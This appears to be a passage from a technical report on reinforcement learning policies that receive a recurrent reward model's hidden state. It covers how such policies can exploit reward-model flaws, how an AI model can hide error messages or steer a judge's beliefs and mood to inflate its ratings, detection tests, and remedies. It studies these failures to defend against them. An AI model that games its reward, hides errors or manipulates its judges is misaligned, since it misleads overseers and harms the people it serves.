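All four policies should use the same off-policy algorithm, and the recurrent ones should train on whole episodes. The experimenter should try the same number of settings for each policy, say 30, and take the final results from fresh runs. They should choose the settings by learned return, because that is the only measure a developer with human labels has, and then report the true return.

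The main result would be a plot of true return against environment steps. The step count should include any steps a method uses before policy training, such as extra trajectories for extracting an automaton. Computer time would go in a separate plot. A useful summary would be the number of steps each policy needs to reach 90% of the return of an agent trained with the true reward and true hidden state, along with the share of runs that never reach it.

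When a recurrent run fails, the experimenter should check whether it ever reached the treasure with the key. If it didn't, an exploration bonus might help. If it did, a small classifier trained to read the key bit from the policy's memory would show whether the policy failed to store the bit or failed to use it.

Copies of the same reward model can differ a good deal, so the comparison should be repeated on several of them. Ten copies with five runs for each policy make 200 runs. At 400,000 steps per run, ten times what Early and colleagues used, the total is 80 million steps, and tuning on a single copy would add 48 million. A university laboratory could easily run this experiment, since a single run in Malegaonkar and colleagues' study took 20 million steps.

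## Checking whether the policy exploits the reward model's internal state

At every step, an augmented policy receives the reward model's hidden state, which the reward model uses to compute later rewards. If the reward model gives too much reward in certain hidden states, the policy can learn to act differently in those states. It can also learn to bring them about, because its actions drive the hidden state's updates. A recurrent policy trained on the same rewards has the same incentive but must infer the hidden state.

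If the two designs meet the conditions for equivalence, they have the same maximum learned return, and any exploit open to an augmented policy is also open to an ideal recurrent one. Passing on the hidden vector therefore doesn't increase the learned return from the best exploit, but it may make exploits easier to find.

### A constructed example

In a hypothetical larger version of the Key task, an agent needs 40 of its 100 steps to fetch the key and reach the treasure. An agent that does this earns 1 on each of the remaining 60 steps, so its learned return and true return are both 60.

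Now suppose the reward model has a flaw. Its training data contain hardly any agents that hover just outside the key zone. When an agent jitters at the zone's edge for about ten steps without going in, the hidden vector reaches values that it never took in training, and from then on the model pays 1.4 for each step in the treasure zone. This agent arrives ten steps later than an honest one and collects 50 × 1.4 = 70. Its true return is 0 because it never took the key. (All of these numbers are invented.)

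An ideal policy of either design would jitter, because jittering earns a learned return of 70 and the honest route earns 60. A real policy has to work out when to stop jittering, and the right moment varies because noise in the agent's movements makes the vector change sooner in some episodes than in others. Suppose an agent that always leaves after ten steps triggers the flaw in 60% of episodes and earns nothing in the rest. Its average learned return is 0.6 × 70 = 42, so training favours the honest route. An augmented policy can leave as soon as the vector changes. If that takes ten steps on average, it earns about 70, and training favours the exploit. A recurrent policy could do the same only if it had its own copy of δ that was accurate even where δ behaves strangely.

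The hidden vector also helps the policy learn exploits it finds by accident. After one lucky visit, the value estimate for "treasure zone with this vector" rises, and later updates spread that value back to the vectors that lead there. An augmented policy learns the value of the key in the same way, so anything that helps it learn the task faster can also help it learn the exploit.

An augmented policy may, however, have fewer chances to discover an error in the reward model by accident, because it should find the intended route sooner and then act less randomly. A recurrent policy that needs ten times as many steps has far more chances to find one. If the flaw is a spot in the square where the model gives too much reward, the agent can exploit it using only its position, so the hidden vector gives no advantage. The extra risk should be greatest for flaws like the one above, where the agent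 has to react to the vector.

### Accidental features and unfamiliar vectors

The worry covers three faults, which need different checks:

- The policy depends on accidental features of the hidden vector.
- The policy pushes the vector outside the range of the labelled data.
- The vector stands for the judge's mood or beliefs, and the policy steers them.

In the Key task, the hidden vectors record the agent's starting position, which is an accidental feature. A policy that reads it may take different routes for no good reason. Even if the reward model gives slightly more reward to agents that started on the left, the policy can't exploit this because it can't choose where it starts. It can exploit such a dependence when the agent controls the feature, as it controls how long it stays in the treasure zone.

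Early and colleagues found this flaw in their own model by using a hand-written trajectory, in which a long stay made the vector drift from "no key" to "key". Exploiting it would probably have gained an agent little. An agent that starts halfway between the zones loses only four steps in the treasure zone by fetching the key, so skipping the key helps only if the drift takes fewer than four steps. The agents did well by the true rule, so few can have relied on the drift, but more might have done so in a task with a longer detour.

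The agents that kept digging in one cell of Li and colleagues' mining task were raising their belief that they had gold, which could be wrong. In the 2022 version, each move carried a penalty of 0.05, so they could raise this belief with little penalty by digging again in the same cell. A method that counted only one dig per cell was much more robust. The paper describes the simpler methods as prone to "exploit errors in their own model". The agents trained on true rewards, so they were not exploiting a reward model.

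The same behaviour could become exploitation if the reward also depended on the belief. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives the policy a belief over automaton states and also extends the reward function to beliefs. Suppose a developer combined such a reward with the independent update from the mining task, and set the reward for a delivery equal to the belief that the agent has gold. At a cell with a 30% chance of gold, digging ten times instead of once would raise the learned reward from 0.3 to $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 0.97, while the true average reward stayed at 0.3.

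### Steering the judge

If the hidden vector represents the judge's mental state, a reward model can predict people's ratings perfectly and still mislead the policy. The policy can earn higher ratings by influencing the judge's mood or beliefs instead of doing the task better. Whether that is exploitation depends on the true objective.

Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should cater to a bias that the reward model has learned, as in their holiday-planning example. A footnote connects this question to the difference between what people want and what they would like to want, and between experienced and remembered enjoyment. They argue that the reward model needs to include the bias either way.

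Beliefs are easier to analyse than moods, because there is a fact for the judge to be wrong about. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider people who see only part of what happened. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Let $\vec{s}$ be the true sequence of states and $\vec{o}$ what the person sees of it. If $\vec{s}$ determines $\vec{o}$, the learned return approaches

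$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec{o})}\big[G(\vec{s}\,')\big],$$

where $B$ is the person's belief about what happened and $G$ is the true return. To put invented numbers on it, let a failed installation be worth −5 and an untouched system 0. A visible error message gets a rating of −5. If the assistant hides the message and the person is 90% sure that it left the system alone, the rating is −0.5. The person overestimates the return by 4.5, and the assistant learns to hide errors.

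Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes this learned return but not the true one must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes people overestimate it more than they would the truly optimal policy. In overjustification, it gives up some true return to look good, for instance by producing needlessly detailed logs. They model the judge as stateless, but a judge who watches step by step forms beliefs that a recurrent reward model could learn to track in its hidden vector. An augmented policy would then receive a running estimate of what the judge has noticed, which would be useful to a policy that hides things. This last step is an inference, since their experiments did not give the policy such a state.

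Tastes and moods add another difficulty, because the person may sincerely approve of the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write $\theta_t$ for a person's cognitive state at step $t$, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates events. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 at first. After the first time, he is a conspiracy theorist and rates it at +100. If the system does this for ten steps, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by his rating at each step, but −1,000 by his original standards.

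If a reward model's hidden vector contains the judge's mood, the model also scores each step by the simulated mood at that step, so its learned return has the form that gives 800 here. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding θ to the state doesn't determine which of Bob's evaluations should count. Passing $h$ to the policy therefore makes the learned return easier to maximise without making it a better objective. During training on recordings, the policy changes only a simulated mood, but it would do harm after deployment if it applied what it had learned to real people.

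### Evidence on over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the learned return after the true return has begun to fall. The best-known measurements come from Leo Gao and colleagues (2023), who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises these measurements as showing that the gold score rises like $\sqrt{K}$ and then declines, where $K$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

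The pattern still appears in recent work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions with rewards from a grading rubric. The gold score, measured on a different set of medical questions, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, although the training score had climbed to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while its training reward rose. Those accuracies come from only 84 held-out examples, but in a larger comparison of 320, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The model's answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

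A flawed reward does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every output's score. Every score is wrong, but the highest-scoring output is still the best one. An error does harm when it favours behaviour that the policy can find during training.

These experiments show that exploitation is common, but they provide little evidence about the effect of giving a policy the hidden vector. They use language models, which already receive the history as input, and none compares policies with and without access to the reward model's state. No published experiment appears to isolate that effect.

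*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest experiment, which varied the context shared by a writer and a judge. A language model revised 23 college-application essays five times, and the same model acted as judge. The writer and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings, and people rated the essays separately. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores were clearly higher than the human ratings when both roles saw the same number of rounds. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. The problem was milder with GPT-4.

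This could mean that shared context helps a writer exploit a judge, but access to the judge's context was evidently not enough. In one of the mismatched settings, the writer saw three rounds and the judge only one, so the writer had everything the judge had, and there was still no significant gap. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, which differs from an agent learning to steer a vector. The experiment also involved no training, and it used so few essays that a real gap could have gone undetected.

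*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) varies what a model believes about its grader. In one case, the researchers implanted the belief that graders prefer double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, then tested which preference the model followed. The idea of changing only what the policy knows would also apply to a policy that receives the reward model's internal state, although receiving that state is different from knowing a grader's preferences.

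An experimenter could test this directly by planting a flaw in an accurate reward model, so that it gives a reward of 1.4 in the treasure zone whenever the hidden vector is in some small, unusual region. They would then train augmented and recurrent policies on this model and count how many runs of each find the flaw. A second flaw that depends only on position would serve as a control, since both designs should find it about equally often.

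### Four tests

**Learned and true return over training.** People label a sample of the policy's trajectories at regular intervals, and the developer plots the results beside the learned return. The learned return alone is a poor warning of exploitation. If 10% of episodes in the constructed example use the exploit, the average learned return rises only from 60 to 61, while the true return falls from 60 to 54. At that rate, a sample of 20 trajectories would include at least one exploit 88% of the time. To find out whether the hidden vector causes the exploitation, the developer should compare an augmented and a recurrent policy at the same learned return, because at the same number of steps the augmented policy may just have reached a higher learned return.

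One check is to score the policy's trajectories with a second reward model that wasn't used to train the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two models' scores as a measure of over-optimisation. If the reward models are recurrent, the second has to compute its own hidden vector from the trajectory, because reusing the first model's vector would carry over its mistakes. The second model should also be trained on different trajectories. Pan and colleagues found that a fresh copy of the same judge, without the earlier dialogue, gave scores close to the human ones. A reward model for the Key task can't discard the history in this way, because it needs the history to account for the key.

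**Distance from the labelled data.** The developer saves the hidden vectors $h_i$ from the labelled trajectories and computes

$$d(h) = \min_i \lVert (h - h_i)/\sigma \rVert$$

for each vector the policy visits, where σ holds the standard deviation of each entry. Held-out labelled trajectories show which distances are normal. A large distance means only that the reward model is in unfamiliar territory, and a skilled policy may go there honestly.

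**Shuffled or noisy vectors.** After training, the developer changes the policy's copy of $h$ but leaves the reward model's copy unchanged. One version swaps vectors between two agents at the same position that both have the key. If their behaviour changes, the policy depends on accidental features of $h$. If swapping vectors between an agent with the key and one without doesn't change their behaviour, the policy isn't using the key bit. Adding a little noise tests whether the policy relies on exact values. A drop in return doesn't prove exploitation, because a policy that doesn't exploit the reward model can also be fragile.

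The expected results differ by fault. The table below follows by argument, since nobody has run these tests side by side.

| Test | Jittering at the key zone | Long stay that drifts to "key" | Influencing the judge's mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | True return falls | True return falls | Ratings stay high |
| Second reward model | Disagrees if its data cover the zone's edge | Disagrees if its data include long stays without the key | Agrees |
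| Distance from labelled vectors | Large | Small at the end, because "key, in treasure" is common in the data | Often small |
| Noise in the policy's copy of $h$ | Agent leaves at the wrong moment | Little change, because the agent only has to stay | Depends on how closely the policy tracks the mood |

A record of whether the agent entered the key zone would catch the drift that the distance test misses. A policy that steers a mood can pass all four tests. To detect this, the developer needs a standard other than the rating, such as a judge who sees only the outcome or a person's opinion weeks later.

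### Remedies and their costs

Capping the reward is the easiest remedy in the constructed example. If the developer knows that no step can be worth more than 1, capping each step's reward at 1 reduces the exploit's total reward from 70 to 50, which is less than the honest route earns. A cap doesn't help against errors within the normal range, such as giving a reward of 1 to an agent without the key.

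A smaller hidden vector leaves less room for accidental features and makes it easier to check how well the labelled data cover its range, but if it is too small, the reward model gets worse. Replacing the vector with an automaton state removes the signal the agent uses to decide when to stop jittering. But as long as the network computes the rewards, a policy can still get the 70 if it finds it some other way. To prevent this, the automaton has to supply the rewards as well, which loses detail and makes the event detector the weak point, as with the agents that kept digging.

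**Ensembles** average the rewards from several reward models or take the lowest. Suppose only one of five models has the flaw, and the other four correctly give no reward to an agent without the key. The average is 0.28 per step, so jittering yields a total reward of 14. An ensemble of five takes about five times the computation, and it fails if all five models have the flaw because their training data has the same gap. Taking the lowest reward is safer but may also penalise good behaviour that one model scores low because it is unlike the training data. An augmented policy also needs all five hidden vectors for its input to be a Markov state, because the reward now depends on all of them.

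To keep the policy from steering the judge, a developer could compute every reward with the mood fixed at its starting value, if the vector keeps the mood separate from facts such as the key. Bob's original standards would then apply throughout. Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock in views a person would have outgrown, and can even push people away from their starting point. In another of their examples, Derek wants to be a poet but would be unhappy as one, and an assistant that serves his original wish makes him one. Training for short-term reward doesn't solve the problem in general either. Converting Bob increases reward only from the third step, so a two-step horizon removes that incentive, but clickbait brings reward immediately and loses the reader's trust only later. The most cautious of the eight objectives they compare allows only policies that every version of the person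 rates at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels for trajectories the policy visits corrects it where its errors matter. A few jittering trajectories labelled 0 would probably remove the flaw in the example. It makes sense to label the trajectories with the highest learned return first. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found in a theoretical analysis that a reward model that ranks only about the top 10% of responses correctly can still bring a policy close to the best achievable results. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues showed that repeated retraining with new feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. Labelling takes people's time, and if the policy has already influenced the labellers, they may approve of the result, as the converted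 Bob would. Retraining can also change how the hidden vector encodes the past, but an augmented policy has learned to read the old encoding.

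## What happens when the reward model is retrained

Developers may retrain the reward model many times while a single policy trains. A change in how the hidden vector encodes the past can seriously degrade an augmented policy, even if every reward stays the same.

### The same rewards from a different vector

Take a reward model for the Key task whose hidden vector has two entries. In the treasure zone it computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot h$, and everywhere else it gives 0. Suppose that retraining has this effect:

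| | Vector without the key | Vector with the key | Weights $w$ | Reward without the key | Reward with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| After | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The two hidden units have swapped roles, along with their weights. The original and retrained models give the same reward on every trajectory, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart. But an agent now starts each episode with the vector (1, 0), which the policy has learned to treat as "has the key". It goes straight to the treasure zone and stays there, for a return of 0. If it crosses the key zone on the way, the vector changes to (0, 1) and the agent acts as if it still had to fetch the key.

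In general, let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the entries of a vector. A retrained model with

$$h'_0 = P h_0, \qquad \delta'(h', s, a) = P\,\delta(P^{-1}h', s, a), \qquad R'(s, a, h') = R(s, a, P^{-1}h')$$

has the vector $h'_t = P h_t$ at every step and gives exactly the old rewards. The output layer can't compensate alone, because the update rule has to change too. In an LSTM or a gated recurrent unit, reordering the weights is enough, since all units have the same form. Reversing a unit's sign also works if the right weights change sign with it. A network with $n$ units therefore has at least $n!\,2^n$ equivalent versions, which is 8 for two units and about $10^{45}$ for 32.

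A rotation mixes the entries of the hidden state instead of reordering them, and might turn (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). A standard recurrent network can't exactly reproduce a rotated version of another network's hidden states, because it squashes each entry separately. But a retrained network's hidden states may be close to a rotation of the old ones, and its output layer can undo that rotation.

How likely retraining is to replace the reward model's encoding depends on the starting weights. If the developer starts from new random weights, nothing favours the old encoding over equivalent ones. Starting from the old weights makes a complete replacement unlikely, but the encoding can still drift. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained recurrent networks on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence, mixing stored examples of earlier tasks into the training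 on each new one. Accuracy was at least 95% on almost every task at almost every stage, but the hidden trajectories on a fixed set of trials from one early task drifted steadily. Across the largest gap, 17 tasks, their correlation with the original trajectories fell to 0.59. The time course of individual units changed most (correlation 0.43) and their average activity least (0.63).

A reward model trained on old and new labels together is in a similar position, although new labels for the same task should change it less than a new task would. Early and colleagues trained each agent on one fixed reward model, so their results don't show how drift affects an augmented policy. An experimenter could easily measure the effect of a pure change of encoding by reordering the units of a trained reward model, which leaves all rewards unchanged, and counting the steps the policy needs to recover.

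### Relabelling stored experience

Many methods that learn from preferences follow a loop like the one in *PEBBLE* (2021):

1. The agent acts, and the replay buffer stores each transition with a reward from the current reward model.
2. At regular intervals, the algorithm picks pairs of short segments from the buffer, and a person chooses the better segment of each pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.
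4. The algorithm recomputes every reward in the buffer with the new reward model.
5. The policy continues training on the relabelled buffer.

Without step 4, the buffer would contain rewards from several versions of the reward model. According to *PEBBLE*, earlier work avoided this with on-policy algorithms, which do not reuse old experience and so need much more of it. Relabelling clearly improved the learning curve on a simulated four-legged robot, with 1,400 comparisons from a program standing in for a person. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop with a language model as the judge. The reward models in both papers have no memory, so the algorithm can relabel transitions in any order.

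A recurrent reward model has to process each episode from its first step:

```
for episode in buffer:
    h = new_h0
    for step in episode:
        step.h = h
        h = new_delta(h, step.s, step.a)
        step.r = new_R(step.s, step.a, h)
        step.h_next = h
```

After the reward model is retrained, it has to be rerun over the replay buffer even if the policy is recurrent, because the new rewards depend on the new hidden states. For an augmented policy, the algorithm also has to save those hidden states, which adds storage but very little computation. With a million steps in episodes of 100, the reward model has to process a million steps with either policy. It can process the 10,000 episodes in parallel, so only 100 hidden-state updates have to run in sequence.

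The buffer must contain complete episodes. Many buffers delete their oldest transitions one by one when they are full. If the agent picked up the key at step 10 and the first 20 steps of the episode have been deleted, the pass can't recover the key bit. Deleting whole episodes prevents this.

Updating the rewards but not the vectors does more damage. In the swap example, old transitions in the treasure zone with the key have the vector (1, 0) and a reward of 1, while new ones without the key have the same vector and a reward of 0. If both are equally common, the best estimate for (1, 0) is 0.5. The best estimate for (0, 1) is also 0.5, so the vector no longer helps predict the reward.

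Relabelling corrects the data, but the policy's weights still fit the old encoding. An off-policy algorithm can relearn largely from stored experience, so it may need more computation but few new steps in the environment. PPO doesn't keep old experience, so it has to collect more. In both cases the developer should switch reward models only between episodes, because otherwise the new $\delta$ starts from a hidden state computed by the old model.

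### A recurrent policy after retraining

Retraining the reward model does not change the observations a recurrent policy receives or how its memory encodes the past. If retraining only corrects the size of some rewards, the policy can start from its old behaviour and adjust.

A recurrent policy has more trouble when the new reward depends on something the policy never needed to remember. Suppose new labels show that judges double the treasure's reward if the agent fetches a lamp after taking the key. The policy's memory may hold the key bit but nothing about the lamp, so the policy has to learn to remember the lamp from delayed rewards. An augmented policy receives the lamp information as soon as the reward model tracks it, but in an encoding the policy hasn't yet learned to use.

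A recurrent policy's memory states are also outdated if training starts from states that older versions of the policy saved in the buffer. Kapturowski et al., in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied how these outdated states affect training and used the results to improve the training procedure. Their agent, R2D2, was the first to exceed human-level performance in 52 of 57 Atari games.

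*Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) describes such a procedure. The buffer saves an old memory state and the steps that followed it, called the burn-in. Before each update, the current network runs through the burn-in without learning from it, so its memory is roughly up to date when the main stretch begins. To reduce drift further, the paper uses a much longer burn-in and a shorter main stretch than the original R2D2. For on-policy training, *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) offers the option to recompute the memory states before each pass over the data.

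Burn-in can recover information only from the steps it replays, so if the agent took the key earlier, the bit recording that has to come from the saved state. A newer network may decode that state incorrectly, just as an augmented policy does with a swapped vector. Here the policy's own updates cause the problem, even if no one retrains the reward model. Retraining probably makes it worse for a while because the policy then changes faster. Training on whole episodes avoids the problem.

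### Matching automaton states

The names of automaton states are arbitrary, so $u_0$ and $u_1$ can swap as easily as hidden units can. But the list of states is short, which makes a swap easy to undo. The developer runs the old and the new machine on the same trajectories and counts how often each pair of states occurs together. For 1,000 steps of the Key task, the counts might be:

| | New state $v_0$ | New state $v_1$ |
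|---|---|---|
| Old state $u_0$ | 0 | 600 |
| Old state $u_1$ | 400 | 0 |

Here $v_1$ is the old $u_0$ and $v_0$ is the old $u_1$. Renaming them gives the policy exactly the input it had before.

The lamp would split the "has the key" state, $u_1$, into one state with the lamp and one without. Both new states can start with the old policy for $u_1$, which goes to the treasure. That policy is still right for agents with the lamp, so only the state without the lamp needs new behaviour. If new labels instead make a distinction irrelevant, two old states merge, and the developer has to choose one of their policies as the starting point, perhaps the one for the more common state.

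*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) automates the matching with a stricter test. Its algorithm, JIRP, collects episodes whose rewards contradict the current reward machine and periodically infers a new machine from them. It treats an old state and a new state as equivalent if the two machines, started from those states, give the same rewards for every possible sequence of events. The paper proves that equivalent states have the same optimal action values when both machines describe the task's rewards correctly. JIRP therefore copies value functions from old states to equivalent new ones and learns the rest from scratch.

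With a learned reward, this test would fail too often. If retraining lowers the treasure's reward from 1 to 0.99, neither state in the Key task has an equivalent, because both can lead to the treasure. JIRP would then discard values that are almost right. A developer could allow small differences, or match states by the histories that reach them, as in the table. But matching by histories would carry over the old policy even if the treasure now gave −1, and further training would have to correct it.

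JIRP learned optimal policies within 100,000 to 400,000 steps in three groups of tasks, while two comparison methods fell far short. Neither of those methods learned a reward machine, so the experiment doesn't show how much copying the values helped.

### Four ways to preserve the policy's input

If the developer freezes $h_0$, $\delta$ and the feature extractor, and retrains only the output layer that computes the reward, all hidden vectors stay the same, and so does the policy's input. Relabelling also becomes simpler, because the new output layer can use the saved vectors in any order.

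Retraining only the head fails when the error lies in the memory, as with the drift from "no key" to "key" that Early and colleagues found. Once the vectors for agents with and without the key overlap, no head can separate them. A new head also can't reward the lamp if $\delta$ doesn't record it. The developer can check for such problems by also retraining a complete model and seeing whether its error on held-out labels is much lower than with the new head alone.

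**Fitting a map from new to old vectors.** After retraining the whole model, the developer runs both versions on the same trajectories and chooses a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert W h^{\text{new}}_t + b - h^{\text{old}}_t \rVert^2.$$

The policy then receives $W h^{\text{new}}_t + b$. In the swap example, a $W$ that exchanges the two entries recovers the old vectors exactly, with $b = 0$. The new reward model still updates its own unmapped vector, so errors in the map don't build up over an episode.

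One of Si and Qin's findings gives some reason to expect a linear map to work. In their image networks, the similarities between examples were much more stable than the individual representations, which is what would happen if part of the drift were a rotation. But a map can fail on vectors unlike those in the shared trajectories, and it can't restore a fact that the new model has stopped tracking. A close fit also removes facts that only the new model tracks. The old vector did not record the lamp, so the mapped vector leaves it out, and the policy's input is then no longer a Markov state for the new reward. To avoid this, the developer can give the policy both the new vector and the mapped one, with initial weights of zero on the added inputs. The policy then acts as it would with the mapped vector alone until training changes those weights.

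**Training for backward compatibility.** The developer adds the sum above, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the reward model's loss, and trains $W$ together with the network. This encourages the new model to keep whatever the old vector contained, including its mistakes, so the sum should exclude trajectories on which the old vector was known to be wrong.

Too strong a penalty can interfere with learning the new labels. Si and Qin tested a penalty of this kind, without a map, in their image networks. Stronger penalties reduced the drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but lowered accuracy on new tasks. Protecting the weights that mattered for earlier tasks nearly froze the representations, and the network learned later tasks poorly.

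The developer can keep the old reward model as the policy's memory, so that it still supplies the policy's hidden vector while the new model computes rewards from its own. Switching the rewards then doesn't itself change how the policy acts, and the stored vectors remain valid. The developer has to run two networks during training, which is practical if they are small. The old memory keeps its errors, although an agent that relies on the drift towards "has the key" gets no reward for it if the new model has corrected that error. The old memory also doesn't represent the lamp, so the policy may need the new vector as an additional input.

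### Measurements from recommender systems

Engineers who build recommender systems have a similar problem with embeddings, the vectors a network computes to describe users and products. Other teams train models that take these vectors as input, and those models stop working when a new version of the network encodes the same product differently. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (Hu, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compares several remedies on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and groceries.

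The network's own task was to predict which products a user would review next. Hu and colleagues updated it four times, each time with more data, and normally made it larger over time. They kept fixed the five classifiers trained on the first version's embeddings. These classifiers predicted, for example, whether a user would give a product a good rating. The table shows the percentage loss in performance compared with keeping every version of the network running. Each cell gives the losses for instruments, games and groceries, in that order.

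| Remedy | Loss on the network's own task | Loss for the fixed classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first network for everything | 26.8 / 25.6 / 27.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Continue training the first network | 7.7 / 10.6 / 24.7 | 7.5 / 6.7 / 5.5 |
| New network, no alignment | 0 / 0 / 0 | 26.5 / 30.8 / 22.1 |
| New network, linear map fitted afterwards | 0 / 0 / 0 | 10.3 / 8.3 / 6.4 |
| New network trained to match the old vectors directly | 9.0 / 9.1 / 11.3 | 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.3 |
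| New network and linear map trained together | 3.0 / 3.4 / 3.2 | 0.7 / 0.6 / 0.1 |

The percentages understate the harm to the classifiers. With the original embeddings, their average scores were between 66 and 73, where guessing gives 50. Without alignment, they therefore did little better than guessing. Even the 10.3% loss with a fitted map on the instruments data removed more than a third of their advantage over guessing. Training the map together with the network preserved nearly all of that advantage.

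If reward models behave similarly, joint training is the best of these options when the whole network has to change. A map fitted afterwards would be a useful starting point for further policy training, but a poor permanent fix. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports better results for linear maps, with backward-compatible embeddings causing no loss in offline tests or in live A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on real users.

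None of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a mismatch could do more harm because a policy's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, change the inputs it receives next. A closer test would be stitching, in which a researcher joins the early layers of one reinforcement-learning agent to the later layers of another, trained separately, and measures how much return the combination loses. Even that test would leave out the reward model's recurrent memory.

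Repeated retraining adds another source of error. Hu and colleagues assume that engineers delete the old networks, so a vector from version 3 has to pass through three maps to become compatible with version 0. If $e_k$ is the error of the map from version $k$ to version $k-1$, the total error is

$$e_1 + W_1 e_2 + W_1 W_2 e_3.$$

If each matrix stretches errors by a factor of 1.5, an error that passes through two matrices becomes 2.25 times as large. With the joint training in the table, which penalizes this stretching, the total error grew more slowly than the number of updates. The developer of a reward model can usually avoid the chain of matrices by keeping a copy of the version the policy was trained with. Storing that copy takes few resources, and the developer can then map the newest version directly to it.

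### Version dependence at run time

An augmented policy needs the reward model's memory wherever it runs, so the developer has to ship the policy with $h_0$, $\delta$, the feature extractor and the input scaling from the exact version that produced its hidden vectors in training. It doesn't need the reward head. If an operator installs a newer reward model instead, the software will probably show no error, because the new vector has the same length and a similar range. But after a swap like the one in the example, the agent would stop fetching the key.

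The policy, the memory and any map are safest when released as one package with one version number. The package can include a few reference trajectories with the correct hidden vectors and the policy's action probabilities, so the software can check at start-up that it reproduces them. Checking only the rewards would miss a swap, which leaves them all unchanged.

A similar comparison is useful after every retraining. The developer runs the old and the new memory on the same trajectories and measures how often the policy's preferred action changes. The old policy is a good starting point if that action rarely changes, but if it changes often, there is reason to align the vectors before any agent acts on them.

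An automaton-based policy also depends on a particular version of the machine and its event detectors. A person can compare two small machines line by line, but a retrained detector can change the automaton state even if the machine stays the same. Developers can retrain or delete the reward model without affecting a deployed recurrent policy, unless that policy takes past rewards as input.

When several augmented policies share a reward model, each may need a different old version of it. Developers can't retire a version until they have retrained or aligned every policy that uses it. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* describes a system in which moving all the dependent models to a new embedding often took months or even quarters.
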